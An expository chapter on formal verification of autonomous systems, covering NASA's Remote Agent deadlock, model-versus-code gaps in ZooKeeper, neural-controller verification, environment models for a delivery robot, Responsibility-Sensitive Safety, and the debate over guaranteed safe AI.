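The best-known test of these methods on an autonomous machine involved the Remote Agent, NASA software that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities without step-by-step commands from the ground. One of its three parts, the Executive, ran many tasks at once. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the Executive in 1997 and went back to it after a failure in 1999, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

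Tasks in the Executive could conflict, for example if one needed a camera on and another needed it off. Each task therefore locked the conditions it needed in a shared table. A background program, the daemon, compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state and interrupted a task if one of its conditions no longer held.

In April and May 1997, the researchers modelled the operations on this table for the model checker SPIN. The program had about 3,000 lines of Lisp and the model had 500. The model included only a few tasks and conditions, to keep the search small. The researchers decided informally what to leave out, before they had chosen the properties to check, and they did not prove that errors in the program would still appear in the model. Modelling took about 12 person-weeks and verification about one week. A typical search visited between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds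 or less.

They checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually stops. They found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one made the program do some work twice. All five were also in the Lisp code, and the Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found them otherwise.

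One error was in the way the daemon went to sleep. Whenever something changed on board, the software raised an event counter and sent a signal to wake any task that was waiting. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counter with the last value it had recorded. This could happen:

1. The daemon finds the counter unchanged, so it is going to sleep.
2. Before it does, a condition breaks. The counter goes up and the signal goes out, but the daemon isn't waiting yet and misses it.
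3. The daemon goes to sleep without having dealt with the change.

This is a *race condition*, an error that appears only when concurrent steps happen in certain orders. The researchers suggested making the test and the wait a single indivisible step, the same fix that Katoen used for his shared number.

On 17 May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Less than 24 hours later, the operations team noticed that it had failed to carry out a command. The Executive was in *deadlock*, with two of its tasks waiting for each other. One had checked its event counter and then gone to sleep, missing a signal that arrived between the two steps. The other was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping task could send. The error had the same form as the daemon's, but it was in a sibling module that the 1997 model did not include. It had not shown up in more than 300 hours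 of system-level testing.

The operations team found the cause the same day. The team wrote a patch, but the mission chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. A six-hour run that Friday completed the remaining objectives.

Havelund's group tried to find the error over a weekend without being told where it was. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others wrote a small model of those lines, and on Sunday morning the checker reported the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for model checking than it sounds, because members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, and the checker confirmed what they already suspected from reading the code.

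Still, in 1997 the method found a kind of error that later disabled the software in flight, after hundreds of hours of testing had missed it. A model checker tries every order in which concurrent tasks can run. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* explains that testing does badly here because testers don't control that order, so a test that passes may fail when repeated.

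The 1997 result applied only to the lock table. It could not have covered the faulty module, because programmers wrote that code after the check had ended. The check was also a trial of the technology, with no mandate or budget to cover the whole Executive. Once a checker has found an error of a particular form, someone can search all the other code for the same form, including code written later. This takes much less work than building a second model, but nobody seems to have done it. A verification result should also state which version of which modules it covers.

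### Checking the program itself

Pecheur wrote that the most time-consuming part of model checking software was turning programs into models that a checker could handle. The 1997 work had shown this, and it led the NASA group to build Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into SPIN's modelling language. In *Model Checking Programs*, Visser, Havelund and colleagues argued that the field should shift some of its attention from special modelling languages to real programs.

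A later version removed the translation step. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model Checker for Java Programs* (2007) describes a special virtual machine that runs the compiled program and searches its possible behaviours, including the different orders in which concurrent parts can run. According to Tech Briefs, it suited programs of under 10,000 lines, though it had found errors in concurrent programs of up to 100,000 lines.

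A model built from code still needs abstraction. The Remote Agent's event counters could grow without limit, which gives a checker infinitely many states. In the weekend model, the researchers made the counter return to 0 after 2. If three events arrived between two checks, the counter would be back where it started, and the task would wait when the real one would carry on. Such a model leaves out a real behaviour and adds a false one, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table. Havelund and colleagues later built a tool that dropped the counters and kept only facts about them, such as whether the task's count equals the event's. If the two are equal and the event's count goes up, they become unequal. When the tool could not determine whether a fact still held, the model included both possibilities. The result is an over-approximation, and an automatic prover checked each step of its construction.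 *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* reports that, for this program, four such facts gave a model that matches the original's behaviour exactly.

*Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) describes a checker that runs the refinement loop on code written in C, the language of much embedded software. The checker can prove the program correct, return a real counterexample or run out of time.

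Even a completed check of the code leaves a lot out. The checker needs stand-ins, written by people, for whatever the program interacts with, such as sensors, motors and other computers. Java PathFinder checks code on its own virtual machine, but the code runs on a different one in service. Even a perfect check of the delivery robot's program would not account for the wet floor.

### The gap between model and code

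Plenty of engineers keep a separate model because it is much faster to search than real code, and then the question is whether the two agree. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, studied this in ZooKeeper, widely used software that coordinates groups of servers. They had already written a detailed model of it, based on the source code. They found that it still departed from the code in three ways:

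- The model did in one indivisible step what the code did in several, so the checker never saw a crash halfway through.
- Several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) worked in varying order within each server, while the model fixed the order.
- The model omitted some of the code's steps, such as an acknowledgement. This hid states the code could reach and added states it could not.

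In one serious case, ZooKeeper's code did not follow its published protocol. When a new leader takes over, every other server has to record the leader's number and copy its history of transactions. The protocol requires both to happen at once, but the code recorded the number first and saved the history afterwards. A server that crashed in between would restart with the new number and the old history, and the group could lose data.

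The researchers added the missing detail to the part of the model that copies histories. To compensate, they simplified the election of a leader from eight actions to one, while keeping all its effects on the rest of the model. They then compared five versions, with three servers and up to two crashes.

| Version of the model | Time | States visited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Over 24 hours | 2.3 billion | Unfinished, no violation |
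| Simple election | 12 minutes | 17.6 million | Finished, no violation |
| Simple election, crashes between steps | 75 seconds | 2.2 million | Violation |
| Simple election, crashes between steps, separate threads | 11 seconds | 77,000 | Violation |
| Full election, crashes between steps, separate threads | 8.5 hours | 968 million | Violation |

The second row is the worrying one because the checker finished its search and reported that the property held, even though the software had bugs that could lose data. The search covered 17.6 million states, which would have seemed impressive to someone who knew nothing else about it.

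In a later version of ZooKeeper, Ouyang and colleagues found six severe bugs, five of which could be found only with the finer models. They checked four repairs that developers had proposed, and each failed within five minutes. They then changed the protocol so that a server saves the history before it records the leader's number. They checked the new design and checked the new code against it, and ZooKeeper's maintainers adopted the fixes.

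The delivery robot's model makes the same simplification as ZooKeeper's, because in it the robot reads its sensor and applies the brakes in the same instant. In a real robot, one thread might process the image and another drive the motors, with a queue between them. A 0.2 s delay in that queue would use up 40 cm of the spare metre.

### Testing whether the model and the code agree

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models against the code by *conformance checking*. Their tool generates random runs of the model, typically for half an hour, then forces the real software through the same steps in the same order. It reports a mismatch if a variable has different values in the model and the code, or if an expected step does not happen within 50 seconds. The researchers then correct the model and repeat the test. They found wrong message types, branches and assignments this way.

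Every run the test tries comes from the model, so, as they acknowledge, it may never exercise something the code does and the model leaves out. Such omissions can lead the verifier to report that a property holds when the code violates it. The test is good at finding behaviours that the modeller added by mistake, which cause spurious counterexamples.

To look for behaviours missing from the model, engineers have to work in the other direction, recording what the real system does and checking whether the model allows it. The developers of two other distributed systems, CCF and etcd, use this method. It can only catch behaviours that occur during recording, so it will tend to miss rare ones like the Remote Agent's deadlock. It is still the more useful direction for anyone relying on a verifier's report that a property holds. The method also works for machinery. The delivery robot's engineers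 could log the gap and speed during a few hundred stops, in all seasons and with worn tyres, and check each log against the model. One stop with a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² would show that the dry-floor model leaves something out.

### Continuous motion and neural controllers

When a controller steers something that moves, the system model includes an equation of motion, usually of the form ẋ = f(x, u). Here ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, which depends on x and on the controller's command u. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters set by training. Verifying the network together with the motion it causes is called *closed-loop verification*.

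The tools start from a set of possible initial states and compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system could reach by each moment. If that set contains no unsafe states, the property holds. If it does contain unsafe states, the cause may be a real violation or a loose estimate, and the tool may then look for a run that breaks the property.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition in which four such tools attempted 12 problems. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, far fewer than modern perception software has. If the tools are sound, each "verified" result is a theorem about the stated equation. In one problem the equation describes a cart on a frictionless surface, and in another it describes a pendulum with no friction and a gravitational strength of 1. These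 are reasonable test problems for software, but the results don't justify expecting the same networks to balance a real pendulum.

The pendulum also shows that a small modelling choice can change the result. The angle has to be within a given range from half a second after the start. Three tools modelled the network as updating its command every 0.05 s and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can handle only a network that responds continuously, and it found a run that misses the range. The network and the equation were the same. The controller did worse when it reacted faster, so a proof for one update rate does not show that the controller will succeed at another.

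VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, gives a cleaner example of under-approximation. In the test, the pilot's aircraft is descending toward another about 130 feet below it, and the two must stay at least 100 feet apart in height. The pilot may respond to most advice with any of several accelerations. Some tools could not efficiently check every choice, so the organisers let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the worst one, which brings the aircraft closer together. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools verified the system for the middle choice but found a violation for the worst. A pilot who followed the advice within the permitted limits could therefore still come too close.

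The system passed at 19.5 feet per second under both habits of choosing accelerations, but that doesn't prove it is safe at that speed, because the requirement covers every sequence of choices and the tools checked only those two habits. The acceleration that is worst at one moment may not lead to the worst outcome, since a different one could change the network's advice a second later.

The starting states deserve the same attention. The tool CORA has a tick beside a problem about balancing a pole on a cart, but the tick has an asterisk because CORA succeeded only after Sasaki and colleagues had shrunk each starting range to 40% of its specified width. For a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, CORA and another tool verified the full problem. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide, and the report correctly lists its result as unknown. To use a result like these,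 an engineer needs to know the equation, the update rate, the permitted choices and the starting ranges, and then has to measure whether the machine stays within them.

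## Checking the model of the environment

Suppose the person in the corridor walks towards the delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, instead of standing still. In the worst case they come into view just after a sensor reading, and the 3 m gap closes at 3.5 m/s until the next reading, which leaves the robot 1.25 m to brake. They collide about 0.9 s after the person comes into view, with the robot still moving at 1.2 m/s. Four of the six runs in the original table now violate P, the property that the robot is never moving when the gap reaches zero. Only the runs with a wait of 0.1 s or less satisfy it.

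The robot has not changed. Limiting its speed to 1.4 m/s would fix the problem, but the engineers have no reason to do that until someone adds a walking person to the model.

### How much freedom to give the person

A cautious engineer could let the person move at any speed up to some limit and have the checker try every possibility. This over-approximates the environment, just as the range of braking strengths over-approximated the robot. Which robots pass depends heavily on the limit.

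| Fastest approach the model allows | Fastest robot that satisfies P |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s (standing) | 2.6 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 1.4 m/s |
| 3 m/s (jogging) | 0.69 m/s |
| 5 m/s (running) | 0.16 m/s |
| 6 m/s or more (sprinting) | None |

At 6 m/s the person covers the 3 m in the half second before the next reading, so the robot cannot react in time, however slowly it moves. The checker will report a collision for every design except a robot that stays parked. A sprinter could move this fast, so those counterexamples are correct, but they don't help an engineer tell a good robot from a bad one.

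A model that is too restrictive has the opposite effect. If the model assumes that the person stands still, the checker approves a robot that drives at 2 m/s, and the robot then hits someone who walks. This is the worse mistake and is harder to notice, because the checker doesn't produce a run that someone could inspect and find odd when it approves a system.

Limiting the person's speed is only one way to describe an environment. Each of the main options requires different information from the engineer and supports different claims.

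| Environment model | What the engineer supplies | What a yes covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | A list of the inputs the software can receive | The software's decisions, whatever arrives | No claim about physical outcomes; many combinations to search |
| Explicit | Equations and limits for physics and other agents | Physical outcomes within those limits | Anything outside the limits goes unchecked |
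| Probabilistic | A probability for each thing the environment may do | The chance of failure | The probabilities are hard to measure and may change |
| Goal-directed | The aims of the people and machines outside | Outcomes when they pursue those aims well | Mistakes and whims drop out |

### Checking decisions against every input

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) develop the unrestricted option. They assume that the machine's decision-making program is a *rational agent*, which has explicit beliefs and goals and uses them to select plans. The agent usually receives simple facts, such as whether a threshold has been crossed, rather than exact sensor values, so an engineer can list its possible inputs by reading its program.

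The model checker then runs the agent's actual code. Wherever the agent could receive a perception, the checker explores one branch in which it does and another in which it doesn't. The result holds for every combination of inputs, including ones that could never occur in reality.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still abandon a survivor whom its sensors missed under the rubble. They do not count this as an error, because the robot made the best decision it could with the information it had. To prove something about the survivors rather than the robot's beliefs, they add assumptions as separate logical statements. If the sensors detect every survivor and the motors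 work, it follows that the robot either finds someone or the area really is empty.

The safety property has therefore changed. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* expresses this as a change from G not-bad to G B not-bad, where B means "the agent believes". This kind of guarantee covers what the agent decides given its beliefs, not what happens in the world.

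Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for accepting the weaker claim. The first is that nobody will ever have a precise model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. Detailed models also tend to have assumptions hidden in their code, where even the people who wrote it may overlook them. The second reason is an analogy with people. We consider someone's behaviour safe if they take account of everything they know and competently choose the safest option, and we treat an accident differently from deliberate harm.

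The practical reason is the better of the two. Airlines test a pilot's eyesight as well as their judgement. A robot can also easily satisfy the belief version of the property because of a fault. If its broken sensor always reports an empty corridor, it will never believe that it is hitting anyone. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that the accuracy of the beliefs needs its own analysis, which they leave to others.

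Formal verification is thorough within its scope, and it finds bugs. An attempt to prove that a satellite knocked off its path by a leaking fuel line would always return to it failed, partly because a message asking the satellite to move elsewhere could arrive during the correction, and the agent would then try to go to two places at once. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, describes a similar error in an agent that commands a simulated aircraft. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in each mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulated flights had not exposed this because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel.

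### One aircraft in two environments

Webster and colleagues also ran into the main limit of the unrestricted approach. They wanted to check a rule that requires an aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft. Their first environment model was *implicit*, meaning that it represented the outside world only as messages from sensors, such as an alert that another aircraft was approaching. They could prove that the agent always responds to a 500-foot alert in flight by switching to emergency avoidance. But because the model contained no distances, they could not prove that the manoeuvre keeps the aircraft 500 feet apart.

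Webster and colleagues built an *explicit* model, in which both aircraft have a position, a heading and a speed. They based it on a flight recorded in a high-quality flight simulator. An intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft and never gives way. The unmanned aircraft's sensor detects it at 20,000 feet, and the unmanned aircraft turns right, then turns back once the intruder is out of range. They first used the model checker to examine this single run, then to check 1,001 sensor ranges, from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps. The rule held for all of them.

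They compared the smallest separation in the model with the smallest separation in the simulator.

| Version | Smallest separation |
|---|---|
| Explicit model, instant turns | 1,129 ft |
| Explicit model, turns at 0.83° per second | 929 ft |
| Flight simulator | 820 ft |

The first model let the aircraft change heading instantly. Adding the turn rate from the simulator removed about two thirds of the discrepancy. The rest may come from the time a real aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model still omits.

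Both versions of the model erred on the unsafe side. This did not affect the result because the rule requires only 500 feet. If it had required 900 feet, the improved model would have passed, but the simulated aircraft would have broken the rule. The simulator is also a model, so the figure for a real aircraft could be different again.

The explicit model supports a claim about distance, but it is less general than the implicit model. In the implicit model an alert can arrive at any moment, in any phase of flight, while the explicit model has one intruder, which always approaches head-on at the same height. Webster and colleagues point out that a realistic model might never trigger the sensor, in which case the checker would never examine how the agent responds. More detail therefore does not always make a result more reliable. They recommend checking the same agent in several environments,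 from purely abstract to fully physical. This seems right, and it takes little work compared with building the agent.

### Probabilities and goals

An engineer can use a probabilistic model to compare designs that are all imperfect. Suppose one in ten of the people the robot meets is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, the rest stand still, and the six waits are equally likely. Four of the six waits lead to a collision with a walker, so the chance of a collision is 1/10 × 4/6, or one in 15 encounters. The engineer can recalculate this for a slower robot or a faster sensor. But someone has to measure the proportion of people who walk towards the robot, and it will probably be different at lunchtime and at midnight. Fisher, Dennis and Webster name probability as the most important extension of their method. They would like to verify that an agent never picks an action it believes more likely to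 end badly than the alternatives.

Bruyère and colleagues describe what people want, to try to avoid modelling their behaviour at all. In their example, a self-driving car crosses an intersection shared with two other cars and a set of traffic lights. They treat everything outside the car as one player with several objectives, such as eventually turning each light green and getting cars across without an accident. This player knows how the self-driving car will behave. The checker considers only runs that are *Pareto-optimal* for the player, meaning that no other run against the same car would achieve all the same objectives and at least one more. It checks whether all of these runs satisfy the property.

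When the objectives are temporal-logic formulas, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary model checking for such formulas. An earlier approach, in which several players settle into a Nash equilibrium (where no player gains by changing strategy alone), can take doubly exponential time.

In the corridor example, a robot can pass the check even if it has no brakes. If the person's objectives are to reach the far end and not to be hit, then as long as they can step aside, some run achieves both, and every run with a collision achieves less. The checker therefore excludes all the collisions. The result is correct for people who know how the robot behaves and look after themselves, but it doesn't cover a child or someone reading a phone.

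Goals are more useful for liveness properties. If the person's goal is to reach the far end of the corridor, the checker no longer reports the earlier run in which the robot waits forever in front of somebody who never moves.

### A person who is present but not believed present

Webster and colleagues assumed in both of their models that the sensors are always accurate. This common assumption is a large one, because the decision program responds to reports about people, and those reports can be wrong. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) propose making such assumptions explicit through "relative verification", in which engineers verify the parts of the system that do not use machine learning and assume that the other parts are correct. They consider this the best anyone can do for a system that contains both. It requires a definition of correctness for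 perception software, which they expect to be probabilistic.

An alternative is to put the errors in the environment model, by allowing the sensor to report an empty corridor when a person is there. The question of how much freedom to give comes up again. If the sensor may miss the person every time, no moving robot passes. If it never misses, the result depends on a sensor that nobody can buy. An engineer can instead limit the number of misses in a row. With a person walking at up to 1.5 m/s, the robot satisfies P under these speed limits:

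| Misses in a row the model allows | Fastest robot that satisfies P |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 m/s |
| 1 | 0.77 m/s |
| 2 | 0.32 m/s |

Each consecutive miss that the model allows for reduces the remaining speed by about half, so the engineers will be tempted to choose a low number of misses. They can't justify a low number by measuring how often the sensor misses a single reading and multiplying. If the sensor misses one reading in 100, two misses in a row will happen once in 10,000 pairs of readings only if the misses are independent. They aren't independent when the cause persists, as when a dark coat that the sensor missed is still there half a second later. The assumption register therefore requires a count of runs of misses as well as single ones. Adding a second sensor of a similar type raises the same problem, because whatever causes one sensor to miss can also cause the other to miss.

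The opposite error, reporting a person who is not there, does not cause violations of P, but it makes the robot stop for no reason. If the model leaves out such errors, the verifier may wrongly report that the parcel eventually arrives.

### The operational design domain and what lies outside it

The limits in an environment model need to correspond to real conditions. Carmakers use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work, including place, weather, time of day and the kinds of road and traffic. Leahy and colleagues want the idea extended to other machines, but note that roads are fairly structured. Homes vary in different ways from roads, and there is no standard list of what to specify for a home.

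For the delivery robot, the domain might be one corridor during office hours, with a dry floor, people in view from at least 3 m away, and nobody moving faster than 1.5 m/s. The environment model should allow everything that can happen within the domain. Somebody must also make sure that the robot stays inside the domain. The engineers can keep it out of other corridors, but they cannot stop a visitor from running and breaking the speed condition. Assuming a condition that nobody can enforce or detect excludes a failure from the proof without preventing it.

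Leahy and colleagues distinguish between a system that has left its operating envelope and one whose model represents the envelope wrongly. If a visitor runs down the corridor at 4 m/s, the robot is outside its domain and needs a safe response, such as stopping. If the staff routinely walk at 1.8 m/s, the model was wrong from the start and the engineers have to redo the proof. Both look the same to the robot, since in each case somebody is approaching faster than the model allows. (Detecting such mismatches during operation is a job for runtime monitors.)

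The domain can also change because the robot is in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who behave more aggressively around automated vehicles once the drivers are used to them. Similarly, staff who learn that the robot always stops may start to cut in front of it. Recordings of how people walked before the robot arrived would not show this.

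Some conditions will be missing from the model because nobody thought of them. Leahy and colleagues observe that designers cannot model an unknown aspect of the environment, so they have to rely on their expectations. A more general model can cover some of the conditions they didn't expect. For example, a model that allows any visible object to approach at up to 1.5 m/s covers dogs and other robots as well as pedestrians, wheelchairs and trolleys, while a model that lists only the last three does not. Neither would cover a glass door that the sensor cannot see.

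### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt in driving to set how much freedom the model should give other road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Absolute safety is impossible on a road, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS therefore requires that an automated car never *cause* an accident, and it defines fault mathematically.

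Their most widely used formula gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the following car, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b its minimum braking afterwards. The environment model is reduced to two numbers, the speed w of the car in front and its maximum braking B. If the formula gives a negative result, the safe gap is zero. Apart from the last term, which subtracts the distance the car in front needs to stop, the formula is algebraically the same as the stopping distance that Mitsch and colleagues proved for a ground robot.

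In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined the physical parameters in the safe-gap formula. How hard a car can brake depends on its tyres and brakes and on the slope, curve and surface of the road, and some of these can change while it is braking. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the following car responds after 0.5 s without accelerating, and the braking rates are b = 6 m/s² for the following car and B = 8 m/s² for the car in front, the safe gap is 25.5 m. If the following car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the car in front is on dry road, the gap becomes about 130 m. A car that doesn't allow for this difference can obey the formula and still crash, but always allowing for it would make the car almost unusable in traffic.

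They also extended the formula to cover collisions that happen before both cars have stopped, which can occur even if every parameter is right. The original formula compares only the cars' stopping positions. If the following car is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², and the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², the formula gives a gap of 1.6 m for the same response time. But the following car gains 3 m before it begins to brake, so it hits the car in front.

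In their original paper, the designers of RSS replied to the main criticism by saying that the parameters can differ between dry, wet and icy roads and that regulators should set them. On this view, RSS is meant to make the assumptions reasonable and public, not to cover the worst case that physics allows. Weast, who worked for Mobileye's owner Intel, later led the group behind IEEE 2846 (2022), a standard that lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users but leaves their values open.

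This is a good answer to the question of who is to blame, but a weaker one to the physical question. A regulator can decide what counts as reasonable braking on ice, but the proof still depends on the car's estimate of where the ice is, which may be under its own tyres but not under the car in front.

### Whether anyone can model an open environment well enough

RSS works with a few numbers because it covers a few well-defined manoeuvres. In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Sifakis (2018), one of the inventors of model checking, doubts that the approach can extend to everything an autonomous car has to do. He argues that the number of potentially critical events explodes as a system becomes more open. He reproduces a list of 28 abilities that a Californian research project proposed for self-driving cars, one of which is responding to members of the public who direct traffic after a crash.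 Verifying this ability formally would require breaking it down into physical quantities, events and road geometry, and he sees no way to do so. He thinks that even if a car were no more automated than an aircraft, its surroundings would be too open for engineers to predict every bad situation.

Sifakis and Harel go further and conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems "is not feasible". One reason is mathematical. When the number of interacting agents can vary, verification is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, even if each agent is simple. They add that agents which are safe individually can fail together. For example, four cars that arrive at a four-way stop can wait for each other forever while each obeys the right-of-way rule. They think that only simulation and testing are realistic ways to validate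 whole systems.

The undecidability result rules out only a single procedure that works for every system. People can still prove things about particular systems, or about a corridor with at most three people in it. The difficulty of modelling is the stronger argument, because nobody knows how to write a formal description of how bystanders direct traffic, even though no theorem rules one out.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic. Their 17 authors propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The approach is meant to cover systems far more capable than a delivery robot, so it depends heavily on modelling open environments. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

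- Level 0 has no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned set of causal models, tested against models that people have made.
- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 consists of models formally proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws.
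- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 is the same as the unrestricted environment. The levels can be mixed, with stricter models for sensors and looser ones for people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both understandable and highly accurate. They would therefore model each person with a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to check all of them, as the corridor model does with walking speeds.

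Proponents of formal verification have several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the guarantee is weak over long periods unless ε is extremely small. The delivery robot takes 7,200 readings an hour, and each reading counts as a step. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.3% for the first hour and less than 0.1% for 1,000 hours. The true probability of avoiding a collision may be much higher, since most errors in the model won't cause one. But to guarantee 99% over 1,000 hours, ε would have to be about one in 700 million, and watching a corridor will not establish that the error rate is that low.

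Another answer is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, which would show that accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but such a system needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, and its model might be one that no human could audit. A further argument is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not make them easier to get right.

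Critics concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raised much the same objection as Smith had in 1985, that a proof concerns only a simplified picture of the world. Dickson added that using such a proof would require detailed data about the starting conditions. His example was the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantees covered its software but not the landing. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be, and it does not require complete starting data. Ammann, one of the proposal's 17 authors, also cited a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs to represent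 the soft rubber of the bat, and this was good enough for the robot to play against people. But she acknowledged that the error from this simplification has no certified limit. The robot is therefore evidence that a rough model can be useful, but it provides little evidence about whether a sound one is achievable.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down co-authorship of the original paper, called the proposal "vaporware" in the comments. He found it absurd to claim that sound over-approximations could be both feasible and non-vacuous, and he asked for a demonstration. He also thought that planning for runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last objection fails because the guarantee is conditional, and monitoring is how one learns that a condition no longer holds. Another commenter asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. The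 only concrete suggestion was to assume that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, and its author admitted that nobody knows the number.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gave what is probably the best defence, which is that engineers can often design a system to avoid the hard question. For example, a machine that synthesises only DNA sequences from an approved list can stop an AI system from making dangerous DNA. This needs a much simpler proof, because nobody has to predict which sequences are harmful. Similarly, the delivery robot could be kept in a fenced lane. This approach works when people are willing to restrict what the machine does, so it supports closing environments more than it helps engineers model open ones.

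Both sides agree that a sound model of the environment is always possible, since the model can allow anything to happen. They disagree about whether a model can allow everything the real environment might do and still rule out enough for a useful system to pass verification. This is probably possible for a robot in a corridor, if the robot moves slowly. Neither side in this exchange gave an example for city traffic.

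The work has since moved away from that question. Dalrymple set up a programme on these lines, Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) reported that it had cancelled the selection of a team for the programme's machine-learning strand. It also widened the work on modelling tools from controlling physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally, including for software and hardware. In 2026 the agency shifted the main focus of the applications strand from physical uses to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The ambition to model the physical world remains. The programme's theory teams still aim to over-approximate a wide range of domains, and ARIA's revised programme thesis lists physical control among the possible applications. The first question in the thesis's research agenda is which systems and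 behaviours we can model formally.

AI systems have become very good at proving theorems, as Omohundro expected. Dickson had already accepted that they would help with proofs, but he thought the difficulty lay in the earlier step of writing the models and specifications. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program receives its inputs through interfaces that engineers can list, much as the agents that Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified do. For the same reason, success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can model a street.

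## Checking the property

"Whenever a person is detected, the robot eventually stops" sounds like a sensible rule for the delivery robot. In temporal logic, with ⇒ for "implies", it becomes

G (detected ⇒ F stopped).

The model checker correctly reports that this formula holds for a robot that detects someone, knocks them over and then stops, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the formula does not mention the gap. It also correctly reports that the formula holds if a coding error means that nothing ever sets the variable "detected", since the formula requires nothing until a detection occurs.

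These mistakes are easy to miss because most model checkers give no further information when they find that a system satisfies the property (Kupferman, 2006, *Sanity checks in formal verification*).

### From a rule of the air to a formula

Webster and colleagues checked the decision-making agent of their simulated aircraft against 23 properties. Seven came from Britain's Rules of the Air. Most of the others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good sense expected of a competent pilot. The researchers printed each requirement next to its formula and their reasons for thinking the two match, so readers can see what the translation lost.

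One rule covers two aircraft that approach each other head-on, or nearly so, and are in danger of colliding. Each must turn to the right. With B for "the agent believes", the formula is

G (B intruderAircraft ⇒ F B emergencyAvoid).

In words, whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it will at some point believe that it is in its emergency-avoidance phase.

| The rule | The formula | What the choice allows |
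|---|---|---|
| The aircraft approach head-on and may collide | The agent believes there is an intruder | The sensor decides what counts; the simulated one reported anything within 20,000 feet |
| Each aircraft must act | Only this agent appears | The other aircraft may do anything |
| It must alter its course | The agent believes it has changed phase | The aircraft itself may not have turned |
| To the right | Nothing | The route planner picks the direction, and the proof does not cover the planner |
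| No time given | "Eventually" | Any delay passes |

Webster and colleagues call the translation adequate because the planner always steers right once the agent enters this phase. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the planner, so the planner belongs in the assumption register.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers translated the rule differently. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues wrote G (objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right). This version keeps the word "right" and allows no delay. It suits a model in which the aircraft changes direction instantly, but a real aircraft would violate it because turning takes time.

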